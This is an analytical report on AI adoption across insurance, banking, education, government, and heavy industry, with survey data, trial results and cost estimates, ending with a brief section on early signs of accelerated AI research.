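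The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, as Zachary (2026) recounts in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. This figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, so the many people who cite it as the error rate for all denials are mistaken. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients appeal and 18 win. At least 1.8% of the denials were wrong, but the true share could be much higher because nobody reviewed the other 980. Patients with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal.

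Requiring a person to sign a denial doesn't guarantee that they review the claim properly. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Its system used simple rules, not a language model, so insurers don't need better AI to delegate decisions this way.

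### Who loses from a mistake

Trading, banking and insurance are all heavily regulated, so the amount of regulation alone can't explain why firms delegate some decisions to AI and not others. What the rules protect seems to matter more.

| Decision | Who mainly bears the loss | When a mistake shows | Must the firm give the customer reasons? | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trade | The trading firm | Seconds to days | No | Nearly complete, with older programs |
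| Blocking a card payment | The bank and the customer | Minutes | Usually not | Wide |
| Refusing a loan | The applicant | Often never | Yes | Wide, mostly with older models |
| Approving a treatment | The insurer | Often never | No | Growing |
| Denying a treatment | The patient | Months, if the patient appeals | Yes | Few insurers report plans |

Firms use newer AI least for decisions that go against a customer. The customer usually has a right to reasons for such a decision and, if it is wrong, bears most of the loss and may be the only one who notices. These three factors tend to occur together, so it is difficult to say which matters most. Insurers automate treatment approvals even though they may never discover that they paid for an unnecessary scan, which suggests that fast feedback isn't essential for adoption. A duty to give reasons doesn't prevent automation either, since lenders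 automate loan refusals that they have to explain.

Payments don't fit this pattern. A bank often bears the loss if its agent sends money to the wrong account, the mistake may show within a day, and nobody has been refused anything. Yet hardly any British firms let agents start payments. A bank can release a blocked payment in seconds but may never recover money it has sent, so adoption probably also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Banks could test this by letting agents make small payments, or payments that wait an hour before leaving the account.

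## Students and civil servants

Students and civil servants do a lot of reading and writing, which suits language models. A student can open a free chatbot without asking anyone, while a civil servant often has to wait until the government has bought a tool, checked its security and decided which documents staff may give it. Comparing the two groups can help show whether AI spreads faster when individuals or institutions decide to adopt it, although the groups also differ in age, motives and the harm their mistakes can do.

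### Student use and school policy

Almost all British undergraduates now use AI. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) surveys them every year, most recently in December 2025, when it polled 1,054 full-time students. The figures are from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), except the first two for assessed work, which are from *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025).

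| British undergraduates who say that | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| they use AI in at least one way | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| they use generative AI for assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| they have put AI-written text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| their university provides AI tools | 9% | 23% | 38% |

Universities are catching up, but they started late. If the share in the last row keeps following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it will reach 53% nearly three years after the share of students using AI for assessed work did. The true lag may be longer, because some students who said yes may have meant only that their university lets them use the free version of ChatGPT.

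American schoolchildren started later than British undergraduates. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports Pew Research Center findings that 13% of teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, 26% did in 2024, and 54% used a chatbot in autumn 2025. Part of the last increase comes from Pew asking about all chatbots instead of only ChatGPT. But the research organisation RAND also found that the share of American students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). Nearly all of that growth was in middle and high schools.

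School policies and training have spread more slowly. In the 2023–24 school year, 18% of American principals told RAND that their school or district gave guidance on AI. By spring 2025, 45% reported a policy, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). A year later, only 33% of the teachers in Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026) said their school had a formal policy on student use. The lower figure is probably due to some teachers not knowing about their schools' policies, rather than schools dropping them.

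The share of teachers with no AI training fell steadily from almost 60% in October 2024 to 42% in early 2026 (Heubeck, *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, 2026). Ohio required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, and was reportedly the first state to do so (Route Fifty, *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds*, 2025).

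### Why students could start at once

Students didn't have to buy anything, connect a chatbot to other software or persuade a manager. They do homework on their own phones and laptops, and a wrong answer usually loses them a few marks at most. They also get the benefit themselves. In the HEPI survey, 47% said they were more likely to use AI because it improves the quality of their work, 45% because it saves time and only 19% because they learn more with it.

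Students can adopt AI quickly without thinking that it helps them learn. In RAND's December survey, 60% of the students who use AI said that it harms critical thinking. They may still use it because it improves their marks right away, while any harm would come later. A student who stops using AI while classmates continue also risks falling behind them.

In most other sectors, people want the output itself, such as a working program or a paid claim. A teacher doesn't need another essay about the French Revolution, and sets one to help the student learn and to see what the student knows. An AI-written essay can be excellent and still serve neither purpose. Teachers therefore now have to find out who wrote an essay as well as whether it is good.

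### Bans and detectors

Many schools first tried to keep AI out. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban four months later. But in Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 American teenagers, 23% said their school bans AI. Among those who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had found a tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of that group (about a quarter of all who use AI for schoolwork) got around the block by switching to a personal device.

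Schools can't block a chatbot at home, so many turned to *detectors*, programs that estimate from a text's style whether AI wrote it. Turnitin, which makes software that checks essays for plagiarism, added a detector in April 2023. Washington State University cancelled it in February 2026. Davis (2026) points out in the memo announcing this, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, that the university ran 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in one term. Turnitin claims to flag 1–2% of human writing by mistake, and even 1% would mean up to 1,485 false alarms. A third of the university's hearings on AI misuse from 2023 to 2025 ended without a finding against the student, because the accuser had no evidence except the detector.

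How often a flag is wrong also depends on how many students use AI. Suppose a detector flags 1% of human-written essays and 80% of AI-written ones. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 160 AI-written essays and 8 human-written ones, so about 5% of the flagged students are innocent. If AI wrote only 20, it flags 16 AI-written essays and about 10 human-written ones, so about 38% are innocent.

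The best detectors now seem to make far fewer mistakes than this on purely human text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that a detector called Pangram flagged just one of 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers that served as human-written examples. How much AI text it missed varied widely with the model that had written it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on 306 abstracts published before language models existed:

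| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Abstract that AI rewrote to improve the prose | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84% |
| AI versions after a "humanizer" had disguised them | 1.5% | 4% |

A detector can therefore be nearly perfect on untouched human writing and still be a poor basis for punishment. It often flags a student who had AI improve a draft, which some universities allow, and usually misses one who had AI write everything and then ran the result through a humanizer. These rates come from scientific abstracts, and the AI rewriting went beyond correcting grammar, so they may not apply to student essays. But better accuracy on human text wouldn't solve the problem, since 94% of British undergraduates use AI in some way for assessed work and the dispute is mostly about which uses are acceptable.

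A ban on AI achieves little when nobody enforces it, as university admissions show. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used GPTZero to check nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although all had signed a statement that they hadn't used it.

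AI improved the essays, especially their grammar and style, but Isley and colleagues estimate that using it lowered a typical user's chance of admission by about 3.5 percentage points, after adjusting for about 400 characteristics. The admissions office didn't use an AI detector. Its staff could recognise AI writing better than chance, though far from reliably, and they gave lower ratings to essays they suspected. Applicants who write like a chatbot may therefore be penalised even if they didn't use one.

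Students have begun to win plagiarism appeals, and the ombudsman for universities in England and Wales has criticised institutions that relied too heavily on AI detectors, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) recommends that British universities stop using detectors as main evidence until the tools have been independently validated. Fear of an accusation is still the most common reason students give for using AI less, but the share who give it fell from 53% to 42% in a year.

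### New exams and campus-wide contracts

A university can change what it marks instead of trying to detect AI. The University of New England in Australia now divides coursework into learning tasks, where students may use AI as they like, and assurance tasks, which they complete under supervision. It switched off its AI detector in February 2026 because neither kind of task needs one. Among British students, 65% say assessment has changed a lot in response to AI. In the Ipsos poll of American teachers, 39% now require more work by hand and 39% require more work in class.

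Supervision lets teachers check again who did the work, but they have to spend class time watching students write, and a student can't write a dissertation in a three-hour exam. Some British students also complain that their exams became harder without any extra support.

Some universities later bought the tools they had once tried to keep out. In February 2025, California State University agreed to pay about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That is about $1.80 per person per month, compared with $20 for an individual subscription. Oxford gave all its students and staff access that autumn. Estonia did something similar for schools, starting with about 20,000 pupils in their final years.

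These contracts came too late to affect whether most students use AI, but they can still affect which product students use, what happens to their data and whether poorer students get the same tools. In the HEPI survey, 59% of students from better-off households used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of other students, even though ChatGPT has a free version.

### Whether students learn more

Several randomised trials have tested how students perform after they lose access to AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises the two best known, one by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues and the other by Gregory Kestin and colleagues. The two newer trials are Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, and Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*.

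| Trial | Students | With AI | Without AI | Result on a later test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani | Nearly 1,000 in Turkish high schools | Ordinary GPT-4 chatbot | Usual maths practice | 17% worse |
| Bastani | The same | GPT-4 tutor that gives hints | Usual maths practice | No clear difference |
| Kestin | 194 in physics at Harvard | Specially designed tutor | Class with active exercises | Clearly better |
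| Contractor and Reyes | 211 American undergraduates | Any AI tool | Web and library | 0.28 standard deviations better |
| Harrison | 929 in English secondary schools | Medly, a science tutor | Revision of their choice | 0.33 standard deviations better |

In Bastani's trial, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems, but did worse than the others in the exam, which they took without it. They had often asked the chatbot for the answers. A school that looked only at homework would have concluded that the chatbot was helping.

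Contractor and Reyes also used an ordinary chatbot, but found a gain. Their students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead on a second test a week later. Everyone had the same time limit and earned more for good results, so students had a reason to learn the material instead of just finishing the essay. Ordinary homework often gives students less reason to learn.

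How students used the chatbot may also matter. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains lasted for students who asked it to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them. This result is only suggestive, because students chose how to use the chatbot and only 9% of users, probably about seven people, mainly had it do the work.

The English trial is closer to ordinary school life. For four weeks, pupils revised for about 30 minutes a week, either with Medly or in their own way. Those with Medly scored 14.0 out of 35 on average, and the others scored 11.4. However, 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more of them were in the group without Medly. The test also used the same kind of written exam question that pupils can practise on Medly.

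These trials suggest that AI helps students most when the tool or the task is designed to make them think. Most students adopted general-purpose chatbots without that design. Among American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and 14% use an AI tutor. Fast adoption by individual students has therefore mostly spread the kind of AI tool with weaker evidence of benefit.

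### What a government agency must do first

A US federal agency that wants to give its staff an AI tool must go through several stages, some of which can overlap. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes most of them, based on official documents and interviews with government technologists.

1. The agency needs money. Budget planning starts about a year and a half before the financial year in which the agency can spend it.
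2. It has to buy the tool under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets rules for competition and contracts.
3. If the tool runs in the cloud, as most do, it usually needs approval from FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services so that many agencies can rely on one review.
4. An official at the agency must then grant an *authority to operate*, which accepts the remaining risk of using the tool on that agency's systems. A major change to the tool usually triggers a new assessment.
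5. The agency has to decide which conversations with the AI count as official records. It must keep those and may have to release them if a member of the public asks.
6. If the agency wants to survey the public about the tool, it may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes six to nine months.

Each rule has a purpose, but together they suit software that rarely changes. An agency that began planning in spring 2025 could start spending the money in October 2026. In that time, coding agents went from novel to routine. An agency may also have to wait so long to ask users for feedback on a model that the model becomes obsolete, whereas a private company can ask on the day it launches a product.

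Brookings relies partly on comments that the government collected when it asked which rules hold AI back, and people who answer such a question are likely to have complaints. Management and staffing also affect adoption. Technologists whose projects succeeded stressed that their supervisors let them experiment. Since 2016, fewer than 3% of the government's technical job ads have mentioned AI skills, and job cuts in early 2025 probably removed some of the specialists it had just hired.

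### Counting federal uses

Federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. They listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of 105%, but Brookings puts it at 69% because it starts from a higher count for 2024. FedScoop reports that NASA went from about 18 uses to 425. That accounts for at least a fifth of the overall increase.

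Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only about half of the listed uses (1,818) had got as far as a pilot. Many of the listed uses are also not language models. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 282 generative uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before but a quarter of those agencies' AI uses.

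The number of uses is a weak measure of adoption, because a chatbot for 50,000 people counts as one use and some agencies listed ordinary statistics software as AI. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department, which runs one of the largest programmes. It is most useful for showing where agencies are careful. In 2025 they classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences. These uses require safeguards such as testing before launch, but for more than 85% of those already in operation, the inventory lacked some of the required information about the safeguards.

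### One approval for everyone

The government has shortened the process by completing some stages once for all agencies. In August 2025, its purchasing agency launched USAi, a website where agencies can try models from several companies. It also negotiated prices centrally, and OpenAI offered agencies ChatGPT for a dollar for the first year. At that price, an agency doesn't need to budget for it 18 months ahead, although it may face a much larger bill later.

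The Pentagon moved even faster. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a site with commercial chatbots, to about three million military and civilian staff. By February it reported 1.1 million users, more than a third of those eligible. Teenagers in the Pew surveys took about two years to go from 13% to a similar level. The Pentagon counts anyone who has used the site, so the figure doesn't show how many kept using it. But the fast uptake suggests that staff were waiting for access and that most of the delay came before the launch.

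Singapore avoided much of the purchasing stage because the government employs its own software developers. They released Pair, an assistant for civil servants, in 2023. Albania attracted more attention in September 2025 by naming an AI system, Diella, as its minister for public procurement. However, the decree left the prime minister responsible for Diella, so such an appointment does not necessarily mean that officials have delegated their decisions.

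### The British civil service trials

Britain tested AI assistants on its civil servants before deciding how widely to use the tools. In late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts documents and summarises emails and meetings. After three months, participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group, and people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken.

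The Department for Business and Trade tested the same product with 1,000 licences at about the same time and was less impressed. Staff were mostly satisfied, and Copilot helped them write summaries faster. But those who used it for data analysis in Excel were slower and made more mistakes, and presentations made with it were quicker to produce but worse. The evaluators found no good evidence that the department had become more productive.

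Copilot users in that department used it only about 1.1 times per working day. If the civil servants in the larger trial used it equally often, each use would have had to save 23 minutes to add up to 26 minutes a day. This is possible for a long meeting summary but unlikely for an email. The Department for Work and Pensions later compared users with colleagues who had no licence and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, again based on self-reports.

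These trials tested models from 2024, which were much weaker than current ones. They also tested assistants that help with single documents, which save little time if most of the delay comes from approvals.

### Staff who don't wait

Public employees also use AI without approval. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 938 British public service professionals, published in early 2024, 22% already used generative AI at work, and 45% knew of colleagues who did. Only 32% thought their employer gave clear guidance. The survey covered doctors, teachers, social workers and emergency staff, so it doesn't measure AI use in government offices, and staff who used AI without guidance weren't necessarily breaking a rule.

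Unapproved chatbot use is riskier for a civil servant than for a student. A student's essay question reveals nothing important, but a benefits officer who pastes in an applicant's letter creates the same privacy problem as a doctor who pastes in a patient's details. Blocking the website doesn't reliably prevent this, since officials can use their phones. Providing an approved tool is probably better protection, so a slow approval process can itself create a security risk.

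### The dispute over Anthropic

An agency can also lose a tool it already uses. Brookings cites reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude, through the data company Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. Weeks later, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

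A federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood as of mid-November.

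The courts disagree in part about how much of this dispute is political. Either way, a better model or a faster security review would not have prevented it, because the two sides disagreed about who may set limits on the model's use. The Pentagon can buy from OpenAI, Google and xAI instead, so the designation delays adoption of one supplier's products more than adoption of AI overall. Still, teams that had built Claude into their work have to replace it, and other agencies may hesitate to depend on a single model.

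### When use needs permission

Most American teachers are public employees, like civil servants, but they prepare lessons much as students do homework, alone and often on their own computers. In the Ipsos poll, 62% of teachers use AI for work, although only 23% say their school has a formal policy on teachers' use. So public employment doesn't by itself make people slow to adopt AI. Teachers are more cautious about using AI during lessons. Only 23% do so at least weekly, compared with 54% who use it that often for planning or administration.

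The need for permission affects the timing and pace of adoption more than its final level. Students started using chatbots one by one as soon as the tools appeared. Where staff need approval, official use stays near zero for a long time and can then jump within weeks, as it did at the Pentagon. A survey taken just before the jump would make the organisation look uninterested in AI.

Permission also determines what the AI can do. A student's chatbot can use only what the student pastes into it, which is enough for an essay. An approved government assistant can search an agency's files and, if the agency allows it, update a case or send a letter, which no official could arrange alone with a free account.

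## Manufacturing, energy and other heavy industry

An oil company can give its office staff a chatbot within weeks but may take years to let AI adjust a valve. When people ask how much AI heavy industry uses, they often mix up three things:

- *Machine learning in plants* is older than ChatGPT. It inspects products through a camera, predicts when a machine will fail or recommends settings for a process.
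- *Language models in offices* help an industrial firm's engineers, buyers and accountants with much the same work as in a bank.
- *AI that acts on equipment* moves a robot, a truck or a valve without waiting for a person.

### Early with machine learning, late with chatbots

Manufacturers were early users of older AI. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) reports that manufacturing and information led American sectors in 2017, with roughly 12% of firms in each using AI, about twice the national rate. The most detailed figures for plants come from a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 of them. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% used any AI in 2021. Nearly all of this AI was machine learning, since ChatGPT had not yet been released.

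Manufacturing fell behind when language models made AI useful for office work. The share of manufacturers using AI was still below the national average in the first half of 2026, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate*. But the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that manufacturers expected that share to rise by 5 to 6 percentage points within six months, a larger increase than many other sectors expected.

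Of the five large sectors that Allen compares, manufacturing had the fastest growth in workers' use of generative AI. The share using it for work rose by 14.5 percentage points, or 58%, in the year to November 2025, which implies a rise from 25% to about 40%. In finance the share grew by around 30% to 63%, also a gain of 14 or 15 points. If both follow logistic curves with a ceiling of 100%, manufacturing is adopting at a similar pace to finance (the slopes are about 0.7 and 0.6) but is roughly a year and a half behind. Manufacturing's ceiling may be lower, though, because many of its workers spend the day at a machine.

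Robots are the best-counted machines that act on the physical world. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use at 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, and the total doesn't show how many use AI.

### Large listed companies

A language model assigned the grades in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* based on what each company wrote about AI in its annual report. A 1 means the company mentions no current use of AI, a 4 means it uses AI in production and expects a financial result, and a 5 means AI is central to the business.

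| Industry group, 2025 | Score 1 | Score 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 77% |
| Banks | 8% | 8% |
| Cars and parts | 25% | 25% |
| Capital goods, such as machinery | 24% | 6% |
| Materials, such as chemicals and metals | 37% | 0% |
| Utilities | 48% | 3% |
| Energy | 55% | 9% |

Energy companies score 4 or 5 about as often as banks do, but the two sectors differ at the bottom of the scale. Over half of energy companies mention no AI use of their own, while nearly all banks mention at least a pilot. The figures for cars probably cover only four companies, so the 25% with a high score would be one company.

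The scores agree fairly well with other data, correlating across industries at 0.76 with the Census survey and 0.87 with Ramp's payment records. But they probably understate the use of machine learning in plants. The law against misleading investors discourages companies from exaggerating their use of AI, but a refinery that has used machine learning for years may not think it worth mentioning, or may call it process control.

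### Which parts of a plant AI can reach

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes where AI fits into a plant. It divides the plant's computers into levels, from the machinery up to the office.

| Level | What is there | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors and valves | None, but they supply the data |
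| Local controllers | Computers that run one machine or process | Small models that detect anomalies or keep the machine in a safe state |
| Line supervision | Control-room screens | Early warnings to operators |
| Whole site | Stored data and production planning | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations |
| Business networks | Office computers | Language models and agents |

Language models are therefore mostly used at the top, on data exported from the plant, partly because engineers long protected control systems by keeping them off outside networks. Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity* points out that this separation is breaking down as companies connect their plants to raise productivity. These connections give AI better data but also make the plants easier to attack.

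*Securing Specialized, OT, and Legacy Systems*, a course text, puts the lifetime of plant equipment at 15 to 30 years, compared with 3 to 5 for office equipment, and says that plants typically update their control systems once a year. A controller from 2005 may have no spare computing power to run a model and no simple way to send its data elsewhere.

A plant may have too few recorded failures to train a model well. If it has 20 similar pumps and each fails once in ten years, a model has only two failures a year to learn from. Another plant's records may not help if its pumps handle a different liquid. CISA and its partners say that a model can also become less accurate when the plant changes its process, and that false alarms distract operators and may cause needless stoppages.

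Emergency shutdowns and other safety functions usually run on separate systems. Engineers assess a fixed version of these systems, so they may have to repeat part of that work if the supplier retrains a model. Language models can give different answers to the same input and sometimes invent facts, so the agencies advise that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

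### The cost of a stopped line

A small improvement may not be worth the risk of a stoppage. The average plant in the Census survey has about 170 employees and makes roughly $11 million a year in profit. If it runs for 8,000 hours a year, pays $12 million in wages and can't make up lost production, an hour's stoppage costs it about $2,900 in profit and wages.

Now suppose AI control would cut a $2 million annual energy bill by 2%, saving $40,000 a year, or $5 per operating hour. Losing one hour of production would cancel 24 days of savings. Stopping the plant for an eight-hour shift to install the system would cancel more than half of the first year's savings. The plant could install it during yearly maintenance without losing more production, but it might have to wait many months.

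AI can save more money at a larger plant, but an unplanned stop there also costs more. Suppose AI would save a refinery $2 million a year, a stop costs $100,000 an hour, and restarting takes three days. Each stop then costs $7.2 million, so the AI is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one extra stop every 3.6 years. The company would have to run the AI at one refinery for about 11 years without causing a stop to be 95% sure of this from experience there. Ten identical refineries could gather the same evidence in just over a year, but real refineries differ, so evidence from one may not apply to another.

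A good simulator can shorten the wait. The company can also let the AI recommend settings while operators decide. This is a form of augmentation, and it explains why so much plant AI only gives advice.

### Early losses after adoption

Firms may lose money at first even if nothing breaks. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes three comparisons of how productivity differed with AI use. It measures AI use with an index of how widely each plant applied AI in functions such as quality control and maintenance.

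| Comparison | Productivity with one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021, adjusted for size, industry, management, other technology and more | 1.33% lower |
| Plants in 2021 whose AI use depended on having the expertise | About 44% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |

The second estimate relies on whether managers reported that a lack of AI expertise held them back. Plants whose managers did not report this used more AI. The comparison isolates the effect of AI only if such expertise affects productivity in no other way, and the resulting estimate applies to marginal adopters, which make up about 3% of the sample. A 44% loss would cost the average plant its entire profit. All three methods find a loss, so the direction is believable, but the smaller figures are a better guide for a typical plant.

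Among firms that survived until 2021, those that used more AI in 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and productivity. This rise after an early dip is known as a J-curve. But leaving out firms that closed overstates the rise, and the researchers couldn't tell when, or whether, the gains made up for the early losses.

Plants at least 25 years old lost the most after adopting AI. Many had stopped using management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers, which could explain about half of their loss. Losses were smaller in plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, where a model has steadier data to learn from. Plants that adopted AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people in the short run.

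This is good evidence that old workflows make AI more expensive to adopt. But it concerns machine learning from before ChatGPT, and coding agents may since have made it cheaper to connect AI to a plant's software.

### A chemical plant, a nuclear plant and a mine

In early 2022, an AI system from the Japanese firm Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology controlled valves on a distillation column at a working chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand, because they had to balance product quality against the use of waste heat. The developers trained the AI on a simulator, and the plant kept its existing safety functions. The owner adopted the system permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reports that it uses 40% less steam than manual control did. The AI can decide how far to open certain valves, but not what the plant makes or when it shuts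 down. A company doesn't need many years of evidence to adopt such a system if operators can take over before a bad setting causes a shutdown.

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses generative AI for a much less risky task, searching technical documents and regulations. Its owner, PG&E, has been introducing the search tool, made by the startup Atomic Canyon, since late 2024. The tool has no control over the reactor. PG&E estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year on such searches, the work of seven or eight full-time employees at a plant with more than a thousand. Nuclear plants can therefore adopt language models without changing how they run their reactors.

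Physical work is easier to automate where a company can simplify the surroundings. Rio Tinto began using driverless trucks at an Australian iron mine in 2008, 17 years before Aurora's trucks started work on public roads in Texas. The mine's trucks follow mapped routes and the company controls who enters the site, while trucks on public roads encounter roadworks, cyclists and other members of the public.

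### Robots and the comparison with China

Factories simplify their robots' work by putting each part in a known position. Car makers have automated most welding and painting, but people still do much of the final assembly, which involves pushing flexible cables and trim into awkward places. Cameras and AI help robots cope with variation, but the robots must also be very reliable. A robot that handles one part a minute and succeeds 99% of the time still fails about five times in an eight-hour shift, and each failure may stop the line. Tesla has admitted that automation problems slowed production of its Model 3.

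China is automating its factories faster than other large industrial countries. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, which was 59% of the world total and 20% more than in 2024. Installations rose by 12% in the United States, to almost 38,500, and fell by 8% in Germany and 19% in Japan. They fell by 11% in the European Union as a whole, according to Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*.

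Much of China's lead in robot installations is due to the size of its manufacturing workforce. Its 2023 economic census counted about 105 million people in manufacturing, while the United States has fewer than 13 million. China installed about 34 new robots per 10,000 of these workers in 2025, compared with about 30 in the United States. The two countries differ more in how quickly installations are growing.

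Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Jane Heffner, president of the International Federation of Robotics, credits the national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago for this growth. The federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) adds that the country's new five-year plan directs AI research towards physical uses. Better robots don't explain the growth, because factories in Europe and America can buy similar machines. Chinese suppliers provided 55% of China's robots. Foreign suppliers provided the other 159,000, and their sales in China rose by 27%.

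New factories may matter as much to robot adoption as China's robotics strategy. A company that designs robots into a new plant doesn't have to stop an old line to install them. China's car industry installed 38% more robots in 2025, a record. Brazil's car industry more than tripled its installations from the year before, and the International Federation of Robotics thinks investment by Chinese car makers was the most likely reason. China's strategy doesn't cover Brazil, so the increase there suggests that robots arrive with new factories.

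### Which obstacle comes first

All four explanations for slow adoption apply to heavy industry. Much of its work is physical, errors are expensive, safety rules are strict and the equipment is old. In the Census survey, about 43% of plant managers named cost as the main thing that prevented or delayed AI use in 2021. Another 28% named the difficulty of finding a use for AI, 12% a lack of expertise and 9% employees' attitudes. Only about 1% named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards. The second reason is common outside factories too. Among all American businesses that don't plan to use AI, the most common reason is that it doesn't apply to their operations, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

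The law therefore does not seem to be the first obstacle for most plants, although some managers who answered "cost" may have had the cost of certification in mind. For machine learning, the first obstacle is more likely the expense of fitting AI into an existing plant, including new sensors, lost production and the early dip in productivity. For tasks such as fitting cables, it is still the limited ability of robots. Neither obstacle applies to office work, where manufacturing is adopting AI later than finance but at a similar pace.

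A new plant avoids much of the cost of fitting AI into old equipment. Its owner can install sensors and build a simulator before production starts, but still has to show that the AI won't cause a rare and expensive failure. Checking and certification are therefore likely to become the main limits on how much AI is allowed to control in new plants.

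## Where a takeoff would show first

A takeoff would probably begin inside AI companies, where few people could observe it directly. Everyone else would have to infer it from its effects, and people disagree about where those would appear first. Some expect them in software and AI research. Others, including several economists, expect economic growth to change little at first because the slowest kinds of work would limit total output. A third group thinks the decisive sign would be factories, power stations and robots multiplying much faster than they do now.

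### Software and AI research

AI research consists largely of programming and experiments, so it shares the features that made software an early adopter. Computers can test many of the results, nobody needs a licence, and the researchers build their own tools. A better model also helps researchers build the next one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

The best evidence that a takeoff has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true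 figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

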